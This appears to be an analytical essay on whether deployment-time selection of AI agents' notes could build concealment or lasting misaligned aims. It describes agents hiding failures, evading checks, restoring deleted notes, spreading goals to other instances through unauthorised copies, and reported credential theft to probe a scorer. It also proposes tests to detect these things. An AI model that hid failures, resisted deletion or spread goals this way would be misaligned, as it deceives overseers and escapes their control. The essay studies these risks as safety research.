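If the replacements start with fresh notes, and one in 1,000 sets of notes again leads to concealment, the share of concealing agents levels off at about 1 per cent. If the replacements are exact copies of randomly chosen survivors, the odds in favour of concealment grow by a factor of 1.225 each week, and concealing agents make up half the population after 34 weeks. The company never wanted concealment, but its rule removes the agents that admit to problems.

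Even so, every concealing agent at the end behaves exactly as the original hundred did. As in Lo and Zhao's population without mutation, selection has only changed how common an existing behaviour is. If none of the original notes contained a long-term aim, none of the copies will either. A fresh note could contain one by chance, but removing the other agents doesn't make that more likely.

Filtering can still do serious harm. If agents write billions of notes, an aim that appears in only one in a billion may turn up, and exact copying could then make it common. But filtering can't produce an aim that is too complicated to arise in one go.

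### Building an aim in stages

Cumulative selection might do that. Suppose an agent rewrites its own notes, and the versions that earn the best ratings become the starting point for the next rewrite. It could acquire four habits in turn:

1. It describes failed work in a favourable light.
2. It avoids checks that would expose failures.
3. It keeps spare copies of the notes that lead to high ratings.
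4. It restores those notes if somebody deletes them.

If each habit appears independently in one rewrite in 100, all four appear together in one rewrite in 100 million. If the loop rewards each habit when it appears and never loses it, the agent needs about 400 rewrites to acquire all four. The same arithmetic applies to any behaviour with several parts, but whether it applies to aims depends on several premises, some much more doubtful than others.

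**Selection has to favour the intermediate stages.** The first two habits could easily raise ratings if the rater reads only the agent's reports. Keeping spare notes has no effect on ratings until somebody deletes the originals, so this habit would have to arise and survive by chance. Restoring deleted notes would probably alarm whoever deleted them, so selection may work against this last stage.

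It also matters whether an agent learns concealment before it acquires an unintended aim. If it can't yet hide the aim, it will probably attract attention. But an agent that has already learned to hide ordinary failures, for mundane reasons, has part of what it needs to scheme.

In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that scheming could evolve through Darwinian selection only if AI systems became slightly more selfish with each of many generations and designers never responded effectively. They knew of no compelling reason to expect this.

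A rough calculation partly supports their objection. Suppose each of the four habits again takes 100 rewrites on average, and a reviewer has a 1 per cent chance per rewrite of noticing the problem and wiping the notes. The agent is then about as likely to be caught as to reach the next stage, so it has roughly a one in 16 chance of completing all four before a wipe. If the reviewer notices 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about one in 14,600, but about seven agents in a population of 100,000 would still complete all four. The calculation assumes that later stages are as easy to notice as early ones, although the first two habits make problems harder to see.

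Selection is cumulative only if changes carry over from one round to the next. A company that wipes an agent's memory after every task prevents this, unless the agent has left something in a shared file or on a website. Persistent memory removes that protection, but it also makes agents useful for long projects.

**Cumulative selection needs sufficiently accurate copying.** When models retold a news item in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, half of its claims and hedges disappeared with each copy. Four habits that each had an even chance of surviving a rewrite would all survive only one time in 16. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* reports that current systems tend to fail in very long contexts and often accumulate errors instead of correcting them. Having software copy most of the notes while a model edits a line or two would avoid many of these errors.

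If all of this happened, the agent would have four habits that keep its ratings high, which together are closer to a makeshift solution than to an aim. It wouldn't necessarily respond cleverly if the ratings stopped.

But language models summarise, and Wang and colleagues' agents turned records of particular attempts into general rules, often bad ones. If an agent had condensed its four habits into "keep ratings high and don't let anyone change these notes", later instances could have planned how to do that, including in ways no earlier agent had tried. None of the published work on agent memory described so far includes an experiment designed around this step, which may be the easiest way for a collection of selected habits to become an aim.

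### The model writes the variants

Everything in the agent's notes still comes from the model, apart from what people and websites supply. So the model's tendencies determine how often each stage appears and how often a rewrite removes it.

Suppose a well-trained model adds one of the four habits in one rewrite in 10,000 and deletes it, when present, in one rewrite in ten. Without selection, about 0.1 per cent of notes will contain that habit in the long run. A loop that rewards the habit has to work against that tendency at each stage. If a model instead adds the habit in one rewrite in ten and deletes it in one in 100, about 91 per cent of notes will eventually contain it even without selection.

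In the second case, selection did not produce the aim. The model was already inclined toward it, perhaps because of its training, and repeated rewriting gave the inclination more chances to appear. The counting and simplicity arguments then apply again, but to the instructions a model tends to write for its successors, which depend on what training put into the weights.

The text might also bring out a disposition the model already has instead of assembling a new one. Under Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a few suitable sentences can make a rare, ill-behaved component of a model dominant. If accumulated notes work like those sentences, the aim is new relative to the starting context but was already present in the weights.

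So the reply is right that selection in deployment can't be considered separately from training. But selection can still matter, because a model that would almost never write all four habits at once might write each one fairly readily when the others are already in its context. This question also takes little compute to study compared with training. A neutral run would show which way the notes drift.

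### Aims that spread during deployment

The most detailed warnings about deployment describe risks that don't require stages. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a model that is mostly well behaved and passes its tests, but occasionally adopts an ambitious unintended goal in an unusual situation, such as a very ambitious real-world task. The goal then spreads to other instances of the model.

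Suppose this happens once in ten million tasks. A test with 10,000 tasks has a 0.1 per cent chance of including an example, while a company that runs a million tasks a day should expect one every ten days. Redwood Research argues that such a model needs less ability than one that schemes from the start, because it has no unintended goal to hide from its developers during training and most of their tests.

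The goal could spread through shared code, memory files or the internet. An instance might also start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and use it to alter other instances' prompts or the servers that run them. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives a reason to expect dangerous goals in particular to spread. An instance that cares about long-term influence, unlike one that only cares about finishing the current task, has a motive to make later instances share its values so that they work towards the same end.

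In that case people's ratings no longer decide what survives. A note that leads instances to copy it will become common even if it is useless to everybody, as chain letters do. Whether its goal spreads depends on how many other instances adopt it from each one that already has it. Suppose each instance with the goal leaves the note in three places, five other instances read each copy, and one reader in ten adopts the goal. Each instance then passes the goal to 1.5 others on average, and the tenth step adds about 58 instances. If reviewers remove half the notes before anyone reads them, the average falls to 0.75, and the spread ends after an average total of four instances, including the first.

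This is the spread of one goal, which may be no more elaborate in the last instance than in the first. The spread becomes cumulative selection if instances alter the note and the versions that spread better replace the others. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that deployment suits this better than training in one respect, because an agent's work remains in the world for later instances to find. The commenter also thinks that without reinforcement learning in deployment, a goal would need more deliberate effort from the agents to spread.

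Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that an ambitious goal could displace the milder motives that training produced, such as wanting only high scores.

Redwood Research called this the most plausible near-term route to AI systems that consistently work against their developers, but "still quite unlikely right now", because current systems are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. Among the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos discussed the risk explicitly. Anthropic's main reassurance was similarly that the model wasn't good enough at making and hiding long-term plans. Redwood Research largely agreed but expected this to change soon. It was also sceptical of relying on the absence of such incidents in earlier deployments, since later models are more capable and a patient one might wait for a good opportunity.

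Its real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Grok's posts may have influenced its later replies. The episode is good evidence that an odd trait can become common during deployment. But a name and a manner of speaking aren't a long-term goal, and nobody has shown that later versions of the character built on earlier ones.

### Domesticated or feral

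A broader dispute is whether evolution will make AI systems selfish. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it probably will. According to Boudry and Friederich, he reasons that Lewontin's conditions will hold because there will be many AI systems, they will differ in how well they compete, and developers will copy features of the successful ones. On their account, he also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, and that competition will push companies and governments towards AI systems that are deceptive and seek power. Hendrycks thought it mattered little in theory whether the selection was natural or artificial. Pilgrim and colleagues list Ramsey and Tao (2026) among others who have warned of uncontrolled AI evolution.

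Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions may hold but think it matters a great deal who does the selecting. Dog breeders have selected for obedience and killed aggressive animals, so selection among dogs often worked against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. They don't claim that domesticated means safe, since an army could breed AI weapons just as people have bred fighting dogs.

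They also reject the idea that a clever AI system would evade this control by scheming. A system that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so scheming can't explain where the selfishness came from. *Instrumental succession* similarly objects to the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to preserve itself, arguing that this claim assumes a fixed goal or some existing self-interest.

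A simple version of the argument can fairly be called circular, but a gradual version is less open to that objection. An agent can learn to hide failures because hiding them raises its ratings, without ever being selfish. If an unintended aim appeared later, the concealment would already exist.

Biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. They accept that the difference matters but don't regard breeding as safe. Boudry published a commentary accusing them of overstating how close the danger is. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural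 tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that this was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already acknowledged that blind breeding can go wrong, citing potatoes that turned out to be poisonous. On their view, opacity therefore leads to accidents but gives no particular reason to expect selfishness.

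They cite aeroplanes and nuclear reactors as products that competition made safer. Customers preferred safe flights, regulators set standards, and accidents ruined reputations. But a plane crash is hard to hide. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, people wrote the payment rules, and accuracy still collapsed. Human control over reproduction is much less useful when the people in control can't see, or don't reward, what matters.

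Boudry's argument about deception has a similar gap. He says that deception in biology serves whatever stands to leave more copies, while a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is true of fixed weights, but it wouldn't be true of a system prompt in a market that copied the most profitable agents and couldn't check their claims, because a prompt that led to more successful lies would leave more copies.

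Other authors start from different selectors and reach different conclusions:

- *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes them sycophantic instead of domineering. The danger it sees is that a chatbot will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.
- *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations whose reproduction depends partly on what humans give back. Selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits humans and behaviour that benefits the AI, and below a minimum accuracy of targeting it favours no alignment at all.
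- *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors. It replaces random mutation with a directed walk through a tree of possible programs.

A threshold like the one in the coevolution model can arise in a simple case. Suppose an AI system loses 10 units by helping people, and people give 20 units to any system they believe has helped. If people judge correctly with probability a, then a system that helps gains 20a − 10 units on average and one that doesn't gains 20(1 − a). Helping yields more than not helping only if people are right more than 75 per cent of the time.

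Self-designing systems are harder to classify. Boudry and Friederich say that an AI system directing its own development wouldn't be subject to blind selection, because it could plan. That answers the worry that selfishness could evolve by accident, but people wouldn't be doing the selecting either. According to Lo and Zhao, the idea that control over evolution could pass from humans to artificial organisms dates back to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin.

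Boudry and Friederich agree with Müller and colleagues that feral AI, meaning systems that compete and reproduce without supervision, could become selfish and dangerous over many generations. Boudry supports banning the release of agents that copy themselves. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so, but concede that evolution didn't produce this ability. Copying makes later selection possible, but only if the copies differ.

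They disagree mostly about how close this is and how much to risk by waiting. Müller and colleagues want regulation based on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that similar caution has done great harm before. He blames caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution, and caution about a genetically modified rice for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, take a more practical approach and propose measuring how evolvable a whole system is, including everything around the model. Obvious things to measure would include the number of new instances that each affected instance reaches and the rates at which agents add and lose particular instructions.

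### Changed behaviour and lasting aims

Much of the evidence on selection after training concerns behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents became less accurate, but they couldn't plan for the market, so the researchers rule out scheming. Ying and colleagues' bidders made more false claims after one rewrite, but they did so to win contracts, the goal the researchers had given them. Shao and colleagues' coding agents refused fewer malicious requests after reading their own notes.

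Neither these experiments nor Wang and colleagues' work on inherited mistakes tested whether agents had acquired an aim that lasted beyond the task. They show that selected or self-written text can change what agents do, sometimes by a lot. A changed success or refusal rate could come from a new aim, a new habit, or a different reading of the instructions.

Reports of AI systems lying or protecting themselves are also hard to interpret. Boudry thinks the systems only appear to deceive, and compares this to a chatbot declaring its love. *Instrumental succession* explains reported self-preservation as mimicry of human behaviour in the training data. Mimicry may well explain where the behaviour came from, but not how dangerous it is. A model that reliably imitated someone with a secret plan across many tasks, and had the means to carry out the plan, would be about as dangerous as a model that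 actually had one.

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay offers the attack on Hugging Face as a counterexample, because the agents stole credentials and avoided detection. The agents did persistently pursue a result, using several methods. But METR found that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This connects the attack to the agents' task, and doesn't suggest that they had an aim that would have continued after the task or had been built up by selection among messages.

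*Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* proposes testing whether a previously aligned model continues misaligned behaviour that it inherits from another model's work. This would measure one necessary step in the spread of a goal through text, which is that the models that read the text adopt the goal. But a model might continue the behaviour once and drop it on the next task, so the test would need to track the behaviour across several tasks and instances.

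Researchers could test for a lasting aim by comparing two sets of notes, one from a loop that kept the best-rated versions and one from a neutral run. They would give each set to 100 fresh agents working on unrelated tasks, and offer the agents a chance to serve the suspected aim in a way that would slightly lower their scores. They would then block the usual way of serving it. If 30 agents with the selected notes found another way, against two with the neutral notes, the selected notes would contain something much more like an aim than a habit. To check whether selection in stages had been necessary, the researchers could give another 100 agents the best of many notes, each written independently from the original. Finally, they would remove the notes. Because the weights never change, an aim stored in the text should disappear, and one that remained would have come from training.
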